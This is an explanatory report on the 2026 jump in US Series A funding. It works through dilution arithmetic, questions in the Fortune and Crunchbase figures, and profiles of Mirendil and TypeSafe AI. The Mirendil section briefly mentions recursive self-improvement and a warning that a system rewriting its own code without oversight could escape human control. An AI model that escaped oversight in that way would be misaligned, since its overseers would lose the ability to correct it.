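# The Rise in Series A Funding in 2026

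## What Fortune reported and how a Series A round works

A Series A is the funding round that normally follows a startup's seed round, its first substantial outside funding. The company sells new shares, mainly to venture capital firms, and uses the money to grow by hiring more engineers and salespeople and making its product suit more than its first few customers. Later rounds are called Series B, Series C and so on, until the company is sold, goes public or closes. The letter has no legal meaning, so the company decides what to call its round, and no regulator sets a minimum size or revenue test for a Series A.

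Custom only loosely limits the size of a Series A round. *Series A funding* (2026), a guide for founders from Carta, which makes software that startups use to track their shareholders, gives $5 million to $15 million as the usual range in recent years. But in 2026 a handful of AI companies raised hundreds of millions of dollars in Series A rounds, and two of them raised a billion or more.

On 19 November 2026, Fortune reported that US startups had raised $42 billion in Series A rounds from January to October, 60% more than a year earlier, while the number of rounds had hardly changed. *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren’t getting more chances* (Chittum, 2026) uses data from Crunchbase, a company that keeps a database of startup funding. The article claims that the round itself has changed and that founders are getting no more chances to raise one. How far the figures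 support either claim depends on how a Series A round works and what Crunchbase counted.

### Where the money comes from

Venture capital is money that professional investors put into young private companies in return for shares. The National Venture Capital Association, the industry's American trade body, describes the usual arrangement in its yearbook, NVCA (2026). A fund is a limited partnership with a fixed life, typically of ten years. The venture firm runs the fund and picks the companies. Pension funds, university endowments, wealthy families and sovereign wealth funds supply the cash and have no part in daily decisions. The firm calls for the cash in pieces over three to five years, as it finds companies to back. It typically charges 2% a year of the money investors have promised and keeps 20% of the profits above an agreed minimum return.

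The yearbook cites research on early-stage portfolios in which about 34% of investments ended in total loss, while 23% returned 50% a year or better. In a typical successful fund, the best one to three companies may bring in more than all the others together. Investors therefore risk less by overpaying for a good company than by missing the one that pays for the whole fund, which helps explain prices that would look reckless in other kinds of business.

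### From seed to Series A

A seed round pays for a first product and the first few hires. Seed rounds historically raised $1 million to $3 million, according to NVCA, although the median on Carta's platform had reached $4.5 million by the second quarter of 2026. Seed investors often sign a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), which entitles them to shares later, when the company next sells stock at a fixed price, usually at a discount or under a cap on the valuation. If the discount is 20% and the new investors pay $6 a share, the SAFE holder pays $4.80. A SAFE lets both sides put off valuing a company with little or no revenue, and the paperwork can take days instead of months.

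The Series A is normally the first priced round, in which founders and investors agree on a value for the company and so on a price per share. The SAFEs turn into stock at the same time. By then the company is supposed to have a product on the market and some evidence that people want it. Carta tells founders to expect harder questions too, such as whether customers come back, whether revenue is growing fairly predictably, and whether each new customer brings in enough to cover the cost of winning them.

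Founders pitch to several firms, hoping more than one will bid. A firm that wants to invest sends a term sheet, a short document with the amount, the proposed valuation and the main conditions. Once the founders sign, that firm becomes the lead investor. It usually takes a board seat and often brings in other investors to fill the round. Lawyers then examine the company's finances and history and draft the contracts. Carta advises allowing six to eight weeks for this work.

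The standard definition of a Series A has changed. The glossary in NVCA's yearbook defines it as formerly the first institutional money a company raised and now typically the second. The yearbook also notes that the median seed-stage company in 2025 was valued at $16 million before the new investment, which would have been a healthy Series A valuation a decade earlier. Series A totals from different years may therefore cover rounds raised at different points in a company's life.

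### One round in numbers

An invented startup has 8 million shares, including those reserved for employees. Investors agree to put in $12 million at a pre-money valuation of $48 million, the company's agreed value before the investment. Dividing $48 million by 8 million shares gives a price of $6 a share, so the $12 million buys 2 million new shares and brings the total to 10 million. At $6 each, those 10 million shares give a post-money valuation, the agreed value after the investment, of $60 million, which equals the pre-money valuation plus the $12 million invested. The investors own 12/60 of the company, or 20%.

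| Holder | Shares before | Stake before | Shares after | Stake after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 4.8 million | 60% | 4.8 million | 48% |
| Seed investors | 1.6 million | 20% | 1.6 million | 16% |
| Employees | 1.6 million | 20% | 1.6 million | 16% |
| Series A investors | – | – | 2.0 million | 20% |
| Total | 8.0 million | 100% | 10.0 million | 100% |

Every earlier holder's percentage has fallen by a fifth, though none of them has sold a share. This is called dilution. In general, if investors put in an amount *I* at a pre-money valuation *P*, they receive *I*/(*P* + *I*) of the company, and each earlier stake shrinks to *P*/(*P* + *I*) of its former size. The founders' stake is worth $28.8 million on paper both before the round (60% of $48 million) and immediately after it (48% of $60 million), but they have given up a fifth of their claim on the company's future value and some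 control over the company.

These proportions are typical. On Carta's platform, the median Series A in the second quarter of 2026 was $14.7 million, and median dilution was 18.7%. Founders tend to lose more than the formula suggests, because SAFEs convert and companies create new employee shares around the same time. Carta found that founding teams keep about 56% of their company after the seed round and roughly 36% after the Series A, which reduces their stake by more than a third.

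The $60 million valuation is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, even though the newest shares carry better rights than the rest. Series A investors normally receive preferred stock with a liquidation preference, which means that in a sale they get their money back before founders and employees get anything. If the invented company sold for only $30 million, a plain 20% stake would bring the Series A investors $6 million, but under the usual terms they could take their $12 million first and leave $18 million for everyone else. They would gain by giving up the preference and taking their 20% only if the company sold for more than $60 million. NVCA cites an estimate by Gornall and Strebulaev that post-money valuations overstate the fair value of companies by about half for reasons like this.

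### The November figures

Fortune reported $42 billion in Series A funding for the ten months to the end of October, 60% more than the year before. From 2023 through 2025, there were an average of 1,200 Series A rounds of at least $1 million per year, and Chittum said 2026 has "largely held that trend, give or take 100 deals". The amount raised has almost doubled since 2023.

If $42 billion is 160% of the earlier figure, startups raised about $26 billion in the same months of 2025, and the increase is about $16 billion. If funding has almost doubled since 2023, the total that year was a little above $21 billion. Provided that Fortune compared the same months in each year, at least three quarters of the rise since 2023 came in the past twelve months. Series A funding was already growing before then, but much more slowly.

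Fortune relied on one investor to explain the causes: Roseanne Wincek, a co-founder of the early-stage firm Renegade Partners. She said startups cost more to run because computing power and skilled people in San Francisco are expensive. Investors also have more capital than ever, and a multi-stage firm, one that invests at every stage from seed to shortly before a stock market listing, sees little difference between a $10 million cheque and a $50 million one. Companies now need more revenue to raise each round, too. Annual recurring revenue (subscription or contract revenue expressed as a yearly rate) of $1 million was once enough for a Series A, but is now what a company needs for a decent seed round. Wincek made an exception for founders with outstanding careers, who can raise very large sums "with a deck and nothing else".

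These are an experienced investor's impressions, and all of them are plausible, but they describe different companies. A higher bar matters to a founder with $1 million of revenue and no famous employer on their CV, while pedigree matters to someone who left a leading AI lab in the spring. A national total doesn't show how much money went to each kind of founder.

### Ten months or twelve

The number of rounds is the least reliable of the November figures. The average of 1,200 rounds is for a full year, while the $42 billion covers ten months. Fortune doesn't make clear whether the 2026 count is for rounds through October or a projection for the whole year, so it's unclear which of those two figures it can be directly compared with.

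If the 1,200 figure is a projection for the full year, it implies about 1,000 rounds in ten months, and dividing $42 billion by 1,000 gives a mean round of $42 million. If startups had already closed 1,200 rounds by the end of October, the mean is $35 million and the year is on pace for about 1,440 rounds. The table compares the two readings and assumes that 2025 was an average year and that rounds are spread evenly over the months.

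| | 2026 count is a full-year projection | 2026 count covers ten months |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds, January–October 2026 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Mean round | $42 million | $35 million |
| Mean round a year earlier | $26 million | $26 million |
| Rise in the mean | 60% | 33% |
| Pace for the full year | 1,200 | 1,440 |

On the first reading, Fortune is right that the number of rounds is flat and that the whole increase comes from bigger rounds. On the second, founders have about a fifth more chances to raise a round, the average round has grown by a third, and the headline is wrong. The margin of 100 deals either way adds uncertainty, but the two readings still differ. The first is more likely, because Fortune compared the 2026 figure directly with annual averages and concluded that the count had not grown, which would be an odd conclusion if the year were running 20% ahead. This is still an inference,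 so any average calculated from these data should be given for both readings.

Even if the number of Series A rounds has stayed flat, a founder's chance of raising one may have changed, because it also depends on how many other companies are trying. Fortune gives no figure for that. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly survey by the data company PitchBook and the trade body NVCA, estimated that 5,674 companies raised venture money for the first time in the first half of 2026, a pace that would pass 10,000 for the year and set a record. If many of them go on to seek a Series A and the number of rounds stays near 1,200, each company's odds will get worse.

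### The mean and the median

A mean of $35 million or $42 million does not describe the typical Series A, because one enormous round can greatly raise the mean, which is the total divided by the number of rounds. Such a round has little effect on the median, the middle round when all are ranked by size. For example, five rounds of $10 million, $12 million, $15 million, $18 million and $20 million have a mean and median of $15 million. If the largest round were $1.1 billion instead, the mean would rise to $231 million and the median would still be $15 million.

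The published medians for 2026 are far below Fortune's implied mean. Carta's median for the second quarter was $14.7 million, and PitchBook-NVCA's for the first half of the year was $19.4 million. They differ because Carta covers startups that use its software, while PitchBook gathers deals from across the market. By either measure, at least half of Series A rounds raised less than $20 million, and Fortune's implied mean is between 1.8 and 2.9 times the median. The list of new deals below Fortune's article included Series A rounds of $20 million, for a company building AI for bank operations, and $23 million, for Pulley, a San Francisco AI startup.

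A median can also mislead if the rounds fall into separate groups, because a figure halfway between the groups is of little use to founders in either. Carta warns founders that AI is skewing the averages. It reports a median Series A valuation of about $300 million for companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, compared with roughly $55 million for comparable startups outside AI.

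### What a database counts

Crunchbase and its competitors can only count the rounds they hear about, and they hear about some late. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* warns that the company keeps adjusting its historical data as information comes in, which complicates comparison with its earlier reports. *Hidden First Rounds*, an undated essay, traces the problem to the earliest deals, which companies often never announce. When a company raises money through a SAFE, the shares don't appear in its ownership records until a later priced round. PitchBook-NVCA publishes an estimated number of deals alongside the recorded number to account for the gap.

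Series A rounds are larger than seed rounds and are priced, which makes them easier to spot, so the error should be smaller. Recent rounds are still likely to be undercounted, because databases have had years to add the rounds of 2023 but only weeks to add those of October 2026. Small rounds are more likely to be missing, since a company that raises $8 million has less reason to tell the press than one that raises $800 million. The 2026 count will probably rise slowly, mostly as small rounds are added, which would lower the mean and barely change the total. A count that looks flat in November 2026 could turn out to be a slight rise. *Rising Valuations but Fewer Startup Rounds in 2026* (Walker, 2026) reported a fall in early-stage rounds, but it used Carta's data, which is a different sample.

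Series A totals also depend on how rounds are labeled. PitchBook classifies a round by the series of stock the company issued or, if it can't find that out, by the company's age, earlier funding and investors. Fortune doesn't describe Crunchbase's method. Labels matter most for the largest rounds, because a single one can move hundreds of millions of dollars into or out of the Series A total. In January 2026 the AI lab Humans& raised $480 million, more than thirty times Carta's median Series A, but called it a seed round. The November deals list included a $90 million investment in Linq, which builds messaging infrastructure for AI agents, without naming a series. It also included Pulley's announcement of $64 million, which combined a $23 million Series A and a $41 million Series B.

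A company that has "raised" money also may not have received all of it yet. Investors sometimes pay in tranches, releasing each part when the company reaches a milestone. PitchBook-NVCA found that many of the largest rounds work this way or include money that investors had already promised. For example, $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round was an earlier commitment. That was not a Series A round, but the same practices in early rounds would inflate a total like Fortune's.

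### Five very large rounds

Five of the largest Series A rounds between January and October give a rough measure of how much of the $42 billion went to a few companies.

| Company | Series A, 2026 |
|---|---|
| River AI | $1.1 billion |
| TypeSafe AI | $870 million |
| Mind Robotics | $500 million |
| Rhoda AI | $450 million |
| Ricursive Intelligence | $300 million |
| Total | $3.22 billion |

River AI was only a few months old when it raised its round, which AlleyWatch's *The August 2026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (2026) lists as a Series A. TypeSafe AI, which Fortune describes as an AI infrastructure startup, raised its round in October. Mind Robotics, a spin-off from the electric vehicle maker Rivian, is building factory robots and the AI models that run them. Rhoda AI trains AI models, largely on video, to control industrial robots. Ricursive Intelligence uses AI to design computer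 chips. *$100 million-plus funding rounds used to be incredibly rare* (Garfinkle, 2026) identifies Ricursive's round as one of January's very large rounds.

The same arithmetic applies to the Mind Robotics round, which was forty times the size of the invented startup's. Sriram, reporting for Reuters, attributed the $2 billion valuation to a person close to the deal, and SiliconANGLE's *Rivian’s industrial automation spinoff Mind Robotics secures $500M in funding* (2026) gave the same number. Neither specified whether it was pre-money or post-money. The investors bought 25% of the company if it was post-money and 20% if it was pre-money. Either way, the founders and earlier investors gave up a share not far from Carta's median of 18.7%, but the round raised more than thirty times the median amount.

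If Crunchbase counts all five as Series A rounds, they make up about 8% of the dollars and less than 1% of the rounds. Their total equals about a fifth of the $16 billion increase. Fortune illustrated the trend with a billion-dollar round raised by Mirendil, an AI research lab, but the $42 billion does not include that round because Mirendil raised it in November, after the period the figure covers.

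Eight per cent is a large share for five companies, but their rounds don't explain most of the rise. Without them the total would be $38.8 billion, still 48% above the whole of the previous year's figure. A fairer comparison would also exclude the biggest rounds of 2025, which would make the growth larger. The mean of the remaining rounds would be about $32 million or $39 million, depending on the count, well above either published median. If those rounds had averaged $20 million, they would add up to between $20 billion and $24 billion, leaving about $15 billion or more unaccounted for. That money must have gone to rounds that were larger than typical but outside the top five, perhaps of $40 million, $80 million or $200 million, though Fortune's figures don't show how many there were.

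### Forty per cent of what?

In an earlier headline, on 30 January 2026, Fortune confused the size of these rounds with their frequency, stating that 40% of seed and Series A rounds were now clearing $100 million. In the article itself, Garfinkle reported, again from Crunchbase, that over 40% of the *money* in seed and Series A rounds so far that year had gone into rounds of $100 million or more, which investors call megadeals.

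Those statements are very different. Imagine a hundred rounds, of which 97 raise $15 million each and three raise $325 million each. The three megadeals are 3% of the rounds but account for $975 million of the $2.43 billion raised, or 40% of the money. A founder who believed the headline would think a $100 million round was almost as likely as a smaller one.

Peter Walker, who then ran Carta's data research, objected in April. In *Fortune Got It Wrong 100M Seed Rounds Are Not Normal*, Walker (2026) counted the rounds on Carta's platform over the previous year and found that 0.7% of seed rounds and 2.5% of Series A rounds had exceeded $100 million. He thought that even the statement about money was too high by his data, though closer to the truth. His case is conclusive against the headline but weaker against the text, because he and Garfinkle used different databases and different periods,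 and hers was less than a month long. The three rounds she named totaled just over $1 billion, enough to change the percentage substantially over so short a period.

The two figures cannot both be true of the whole Series A market in 2026. If 2.5% of 1,000 to 1,200 rounds were megadeals, there would be 25 to 30 of them, and they would have to average between $560 million and $670 million to make up 40% of $42 billion. Of the five rounds in the table, only River AI's and TypeSafe AI's were that large. Either megadeals were much more common in 2026 than Carta found the year before, or they made up well under 40% of Series A money over the ten months.

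## Mirendil: $1 billion five months after its seed round

Mirendil is a San Francisco company of about 20 people that builds AI agents to do AI research. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing any errors. The company announced its $1 billion Series A on 12 November 2026, and Fortune cited its founders as an example of those who can raise money on their reputations.

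### From Anthropic to a $5 billion valuation

Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta met at Google in 2019, moved to Anthropic in late 2024 and left in December 2025, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026). At Anthropic, Neyshabur co-led a team trying to build an AI scientist, and Mehta built the first version of the lab's internal platform for automating AI research. They founded Mirendil with Shayan Salehian, an early engineer at xAI, and Tara Rezaei, a 23-year-old MIT graduate who had been a student researcher at OpenAI.

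In March 2026, The Information reported that Mirendil's founders were in talks to raise $175 million at a $1 billion valuation, with the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins leading the round. It called Mirendil a neolab, a press term for a new, research-led AI company, often founded by people from the leading labs. Both firms led the seed round, which Mirendil announced on 24 June. Mirendil raised $200 million, more than forty times the median seed round in Carta's data, at a valuation of about $1 billion. The chipmaker Nvidia also invested, but Mirendil didn't disclose how much.

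By September the company was in talks again, this time to raise up to $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, according to press reports cited in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026). In its November announcement, Mirendil (2026) named Kleiner Perkins and the private equity firm Clearlake Capital as lead investors, with Google, Battery Ventures and Pear VC among the others. Andreessen Horowitz is not named, but it may have invested again, since the list ends with unnamed "new and existing investors".

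Mirendil gave no valuation for the Series A. The Wall Street Journal reported $5 billion, citing people familiar with the deal, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026). It is unclear whether that figure is pre-money or post-money, so the table shows both. The table assumes that the $1 billion seed valuation was post-money, as the Chinese outlet 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026) describes it, and that the seed investors therefore started with 20%. It leaves out any new shares for employees.

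| | $5 billion is pre-money | $5 billion is post-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new money | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| Value after the new money | $6 billion | $5 billion |
| Stake sold in the Series A | 16.7% | 20% |
| Seed investors' stake afterwards | 16.7% | 16% |
| Paper value of that stake, which cost $200 million | $1 billion | $800 million |

If the $1 billion valuation is post-money, the Series A investors own 20%, the seed investors 16%, and the founders and staff 64%. The invented startup described earlier had the same split at a valuation of $60 million. Mirendil's founders raised far more than most without giving up an unusually large share of the company, because investors agreed to an unusually high valuation.

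At that price, the seed investors' shares were also worth four or five times what they had paid less than five months earlier. Kleiner Perkins led both rounds, so it helped set the price that produced its own paper gain. Clearlake did not help lead the seed round, so its willingness to pay the same price is better evidence of what the market would pay.

### What Mirendil builds

To build an AI model, researchers gather and clean data, test designs on a small scale, find out why some of them fail, and then keep a large training run going for weeks. Mirendil wants its agents to do most of this work, first for AI engineers and later for scientists who have no machine-learning team. According to The Next Web, Neyshabur gave the example of a customer who might build a model that predicts a person's risk of Alzheimer's disease.

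The company also uses the agents on itself, so that each model helps build the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic has warned that a system rewriting its own code without oversight could escape human control. Mirendil's founders think people can supervise the process, which they call the "shortest path" to faster science.

In June, outsiders had very little to examine. SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026) found nothing about the technology on the company's website and inferred its plans from job postings. Mirendil published its first results on 21 October, three weeks before it announced the Series A.

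### One researcher and Mirendil-Base

The first result was Mirendil-Base, a coding model with between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Mirendil wanted to see whether one researcher could pretrain such a model with agents. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge number of examples. It usually takes a team of several dozen people or more, according to 字母榜.

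The researcher and the agents started with an empty code repository. They could use general-purpose libraries such as PyTorch and consult popular open-source projects for reference, but could not adopt an existing pretraining framework. All the training data was public, mostly code from GitHub and ordinary web pages. Mirendil bought no data, used no AI-generated text, and did not train the model on another model's answers.

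The researcher decided which ideas to try, which results to trust and when to step in. The agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed the failures. The project took three and a half months and cost less than $10 million in computing, which includes small-scale experiments, data processing, the final training run and the agents' own use of AI models, but not salaries.

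Mirendil then used cross-entropy to measure how well the model predicted code from seven outside repositories. A model reads code one piece at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it assigned to the piece that came next, its score over *N* pieces is −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, came first with 0.193, and Mirendil-Base came second with 0.222. GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and Nvidia's Nemotron-550B-Base followed. If Mirendil used natural logarithms, Kimi K3 typically gave the correct next piece a probability of about 82%, and Mirendil-Base about 80%.

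The real gap is probably wider. As 字母榜 points out, Kimi K3 won even though it had been trained further after pretraining, to follow instructions and complete tasks. Such training tends to make a model slightly worse at plain prediction. The fairest comparisons are with the DeepSeek and Nvidia models, which, like Mirendil-Base, were base models without this extra training. Mirendil-Base beat both, but it specializes in code, while they are general models, and the test consisted entirely of code. The test also didn't measure whether a model can produce a working fix for a broken program, which is harder than predicting code.

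Mirendil's low pretraining cost is less distinctive than the fact that a single person ran the project. Six weeks earlier, another small lab, Magic, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched DeepSeek's base model with about $500,000 of computing. It also said that, for about $4 million, it had clearly beaten every publicly available open base model at predicting text. Magic's figures are for training runs and Mirendil's covers the whole project, so they don't show which company is more efficient. But they suggest that a good deal of the savings came from better training methods, which any good lab might find.

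### Fern and Lor

Mirendil gave Mirendil-Base a short round of further training and named the result Fern. Fern can take in up to 10 million tokens (the small chunks into which a model divides text) at once. That is about 23 megabytes of code, or nearly half a million lines, according to *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (杨, 2026). A researcher could give it several days of an agent's records and ask where an experiment went wrong.

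The limit describes how much Fern can read but gives little indication of how reliably it finds a relevant line. Mirendil has done a basic check with RULER, a standard test of long inputs, and promised fuller results later. On 13 November, the day after the funding announcement, EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) reported that Fern was still "coming soon".

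Lor is the platform that customers would use. It runs hundreds of agents in parallel for days at a time, while a researcher follows their progress and stops unproductive ones. It works with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as well as Mirendil's own. Mirendil's staff use it every day, but when the Series A was announced, everyone else could use it only through a free, invitation-only beta. The company has disclosed no revenue.

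### Why investors think the labs will leave the market open

Andreessen Horowitz published its reasons for investing in June. *Investing in Mirendil* (Bornstein and Aubakirova, 2026) argues that money and talent have gathered in a few labs because training the largest models takes tens of billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. But those labs can't work on every problem, and much of the useful data and expertise lies elsewhere. The paper's example is Cursor, a coding tool that first relied on other companies' models, then built its own on top of open-source ones, and has now moved on to pretraining. Bornstein and Aubakirova say the product and its economics improved at each step.

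Bornstein and Aubakirova argue that for other companies to do the same, they need good open models, which for now come mainly from China, and a research platform as good as those inside the leading labs. Most of the labs have built one for their own staff. Bornstein and Aubakirova think the labs have little economic reason to let competitors use it, and note that Anthropic's Fable 5 model blocked advanced AI research when it came out. Anthropic's terms of service also forbid customers to build competing services with its tools. Bornstein told the Wall Street Journal that the labs were being "rational economic actors", which leaves room for an independent company.

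This argument is strongest for customers who would compete with the labs, but Mirendil talks most about customers who would not. A hospital that builds a model to predict Alzheimer's takes no business from Anthropic, so Anthropic would have every reason to sell it the tools. A block like Fable 5's might still hinder the hospital, since it restricted a type of work regardless of who was doing it. But Anthropic could lift such a block for customers it trusted, and Mirendil would then face a much larger rival.

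Mirendil also depends on the companies it hopes to get ahead of. Lor's users can choose Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and either lab could restrict access if it saw Lor as a competitor. Google is an investor in Mirendil and supplies its computing power, but is also a leading AI lab. Its involvement counts against the claim that the labs have no interest in tools like these reaching outsiders. Mirendil's own models give it some protection, provided they are good enough to replace the labs' models.

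Kleiner Perkins made a different case for the seed round. In *Mirendil*, Hamid (2026) argued that better models do better research, which in turn produces better models, and wrote, "The loop is the product." But if he is right, the advantage should go to companies that already have the best models and the most computing power. Anthropic and Google have had this loop running for some time. Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code by May, and Google has used its AlphaEvolve agent to improve chip design and AI training. Mirendil has a better chance of succeeding by making the tools usable by people outside a lab, and Mehta has directly relevant experience from building Anthropic's platform and spreading it through the company.

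### How much research the agents did

Hamid also wrote that models were no longer just assisting with AI research but doing it, though the Mirendil-Base project supports a more modest claim. A person chose the ideas and judged the results, which are the hardest parts of research to hand over. The share of code that agents wrote is a poor measure of their contribution to the research, because one good decision about the mix of training data can matter more than ten thousand lines of code.

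The task also suited agents unusually well. Open-source projects already show how to pretrain a model, and agents can check a single number to see whether a change has helped. An engineer who wants a model to detect when a factory machine is drifting out of alignment has no such score to use and must first decide what counts as a warning.

Mirendil also did not have a second researcher attempt the same project without agents, so the time the agents saved is unknown. Nor did it test the method with someone from outside the field. The researcher worked at a company full of people who had trained models at the leading labs, and 字母榜 doubts that an ordinary engineer could direct the agents as effectively. Mirendil's plan to sell to biologists and roboticists depends on people without that background being able to do so. The company says it is closer to fully autonomous self-improvement than before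 but has not reached it.

The result is still substantial, because a competitive model that used to need a large team now needs one expert, and agents are likely to improve. An investor has to judge whether Mirendil will be the company that profits from this change.

### Reputation and results

Fortune's description fits the seed round almost perfectly. Investors were discussing a $1 billion valuation in March, about three months after the founders left Anthropic, and the company still had no product when the round was announced in June. Both lead investors devoted much of their published case for investing to the founders' careers. They also made a detailed argument about the market, but they were investing in the people who would act on it.

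The Series A is harder to classify. By the time of the announcement, Mirendil had a tested model and a working platform. But the press reported the $5 billion figure in September, before any of the results were public, though investors may have seen them privately. If the Mirendil-Base project finished shortly before the report of 21 October, it had begun by early July and was well under way during the talks.

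The founders' reputation alone can't explain why the company's value rose by $3 billion to $4 billion between June and September, because their careers hadn't changed. The technical results and competition among investors for AI labs may have contributed, but the public record doesn't show how much each did.

Mirendil had not yet started charging, so it lacked the usual evidence of returning customers and growing revenue. Its investors accepted technical progress instead. The founders' reputation probably made that possible, since few unknown founders could have raised a billion dollars with a free beta and one good technical report.

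### Where $1 billion could go

If Mirendil can pretrain a competitive model for less than $10 million, $1 billion would pay for more than 100 such models. The announcement contains no budget, only a statement that the money lets the company "go further". Mirendil's other plans give some idea of the likely costs.

The most obvious expense is larger models. In October Mirendil was already training two, Mirendil-Base-Large and Mirendil-Base-XL. It planned to give XL 2 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, twenty times as many as Mirendil-Base. If cost rose only in proportion to size, XL would cost up to $200 million. Developers usually train larger models on more data as well, and if the data also grew twentyfold, XL would cost 400 times as much as Mirendil-Base, or up to $4 billion.

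The higher figure, $4 billion, is almost certainly too large. XL was 19% trained in October, which would have cost $760 million at that price, but the company had announced only $200 million of funding by then. Unless it was training on credit or had already received the Series A money, the full run should cost no more than about $1 billion, and perhaps far less. Even so, training one model of this size could use up a large part of the round.

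Agents also increase how much computing power each employee can use. Mirendil argues that once agents do the hands-on work, progress depends on computing power, data and the judgment of the person in charge. If each of its roughly 20 employees ran projects like Mirendil-Base back to back, at $10 million each, the company would spend about $690 million a year and use up the $1 billion in less than a year and a half. Not everyone at the company is a researcher, and not every project would be so large, but total spending could still be very high even if each model costs little.

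Lor will need computing power as well, for the free beta and later for paying customers. Mirendil has a multi-year agreement to use Google Cloud's AI chips and Nvidia's equipment, so part of the money it raised will probably go back to two of its investors.

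## TypeSafe AI: $870 million within weeks of a product launch

TypeSafe AI, a San Francisco company with just over 20 employees, sells Jev, an AI model that makes quick decisions inside other companies' software. It released Jev on 15 September 2026 and announced an $870 million Series A on 9 October, 24 days later. TypeSafe already had a product on sale and said it was making a profit when Fortune's November article named it beside Wincek's remark about founders who raise money with only a deck.

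### From stealth to a $7.5 billion valuation

Diogo Almeida joined OpenAI in 2020 and worked on the research that taught language models to follow instructions, which led to ChatGPT. In 2024 he founded TypeSafe with Sasha Sheng, a former research engineer at Meta, and Erik Gafni, an engineer and entrepreneur. *Jev, an AI for making quick decisions, has been a viral hit* (Shao, 2026) describes how Almeida arrived at the idea. He imagined a future in which AI had transformed the economy and concluded that nearly all requests to the models would come from computer programs rather than people.

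The company worked in secret until 15 September, when it opened Jev to early users and announced a $40 million seed round led by the venture firm DCVC. The round was about nine times Carta's median for seed rounds. TypeSafe may have received the money well before announcing the round, since it had been developing Jev for two years.

Developers were quick to try Jev. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, runs a gateway that lets its customers use many companies' models. Nearly 13% of its paid teams tried Jev within a day of its arrival there, more than twice as many as for any earlier model. Demand briefly overwhelmed TypeSafe's service, and the company turned for extra capacity to Modal Labs, which runs AI models for other businesses. Before the end of the month, The Information's *Jev Fervor Leads to Talk of Big Valuation Boost* reported that TypeSafe was talking to investors about raising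 $1 billion or more.

In a footnote to its short, jokey post *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026), TypeSafe AI confirmed a slightly smaller round of $870 million at a $7.5 billion valuation. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Sequoia Capital, DCVC and several individual investors joined. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, took a board seat.

It's unclear from the footnote whether $7.5 billion is the pre-money or post-money valuation. If it is post-money, the new investors bought 11.6% of the company (870/7,500). If it is pre-money, the company was worth $8.37 billion after the round and they bought 10.4%. Either way, TypeSafe sold a much smaller share than Mirendil did, and a smaller one than Carta's median of 18.7%. At a post-money valuation of $7.5 billion, selling the median share would have raised $1.4 billion. Presumably, either the founders could have raised more but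 chose to keep more of the company, or the investors didn't want to put in more at that price.

Andreessen Horowitz led this round. DCVC, which led the seed round, is the only existing investor listed in TypeSafe's post, so the price came from a firm with no earlier stake to mark up. At Mirendil, by contrast, Kleiner Perkins helped set the price twice.

### A model that answers closed questions

A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. This suits a person who wants to read a paragraph, but a program that only needs to know which department should receive an email has to wait for the paragraph and then extract the department's name from it.

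A developer gives Jev some information and a question with a fixed set of possible answers, and Jev returns an answer. It can't write text. *The fastest-adopted model on Vercel this year cannot write a word* (Constantin, 2026) lists three kinds of answer: a choice from up to 255 options, a score on an ordered scale, and the probability that a statement is true. Jev is built on the transformer, the same basic design as the models behind chatbots, but it produces all its answers at once.

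虎嗅网's *刷屏全球的AI 新顶流Jev，一句话都不说，到底怎么玩？* (2026) explains this with a customer complaint. A shop owner writes that the payment service has been down for several days and is hurting business. The support software sends the message to Jev with three questions, and gets back something like the following (the numbers are invented):

| Question | Kind of answer | Jev's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle this? | Choice | Technical 86%, billing 11%, sales 3% |
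| How upset is the customer, from 1 to 5? | Score | 4 |
| Is the problem urgent? | Probability | 93% |

The software can act on these numbers before anyone reads the complaint. It might send the complaint to the technical team, put it near the front of the queue and alert a manager. If no team had scored above the developer's threshold, the software would send the complaint to a person instead.

Spam filters have worked this way for decades. A traditional classifier estimates the probability that an email is spam and moves it to the junk folder if the estimate is high enough. But someone with technical knowledge has to train a separate classifier for each task, usually on thousands of labeled examples, and it captures little of the text's meaning. Jev needs only a description of the task in ordinary language, as a chatbot does, and the same model can sort complaints and rate security alerts.

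Because the developer fixes the answers in advance, Jev can't invent a fourth team, but it can still wrongly send the shop owner to the billing team. *速度快193倍、成本低444倍*, a report by 龙 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes Jev as free of hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. That is true only in the sense that Jev can't give an answer outside the developer's list.

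### What calibration means

TypeSafe considers the percentages the most important part of the product. Almeida complains that other models perform like Einstein 95% of the time and Mr Bean the other 5%, which makes them useless for automation. A reliable percentage would make such a model somewhat useful by letting software tell which answers belong to the 5%.

According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, a page about a talk by Almeida, the company's training method, reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, aims to make a model's probabilities match how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives answers an 80% probability, about 80% of them are correct. Almeida contrasts this method with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. He thinks human feedback pushes models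 toward safe, familiar answers and away from accurate estimates of their own uncertainty.

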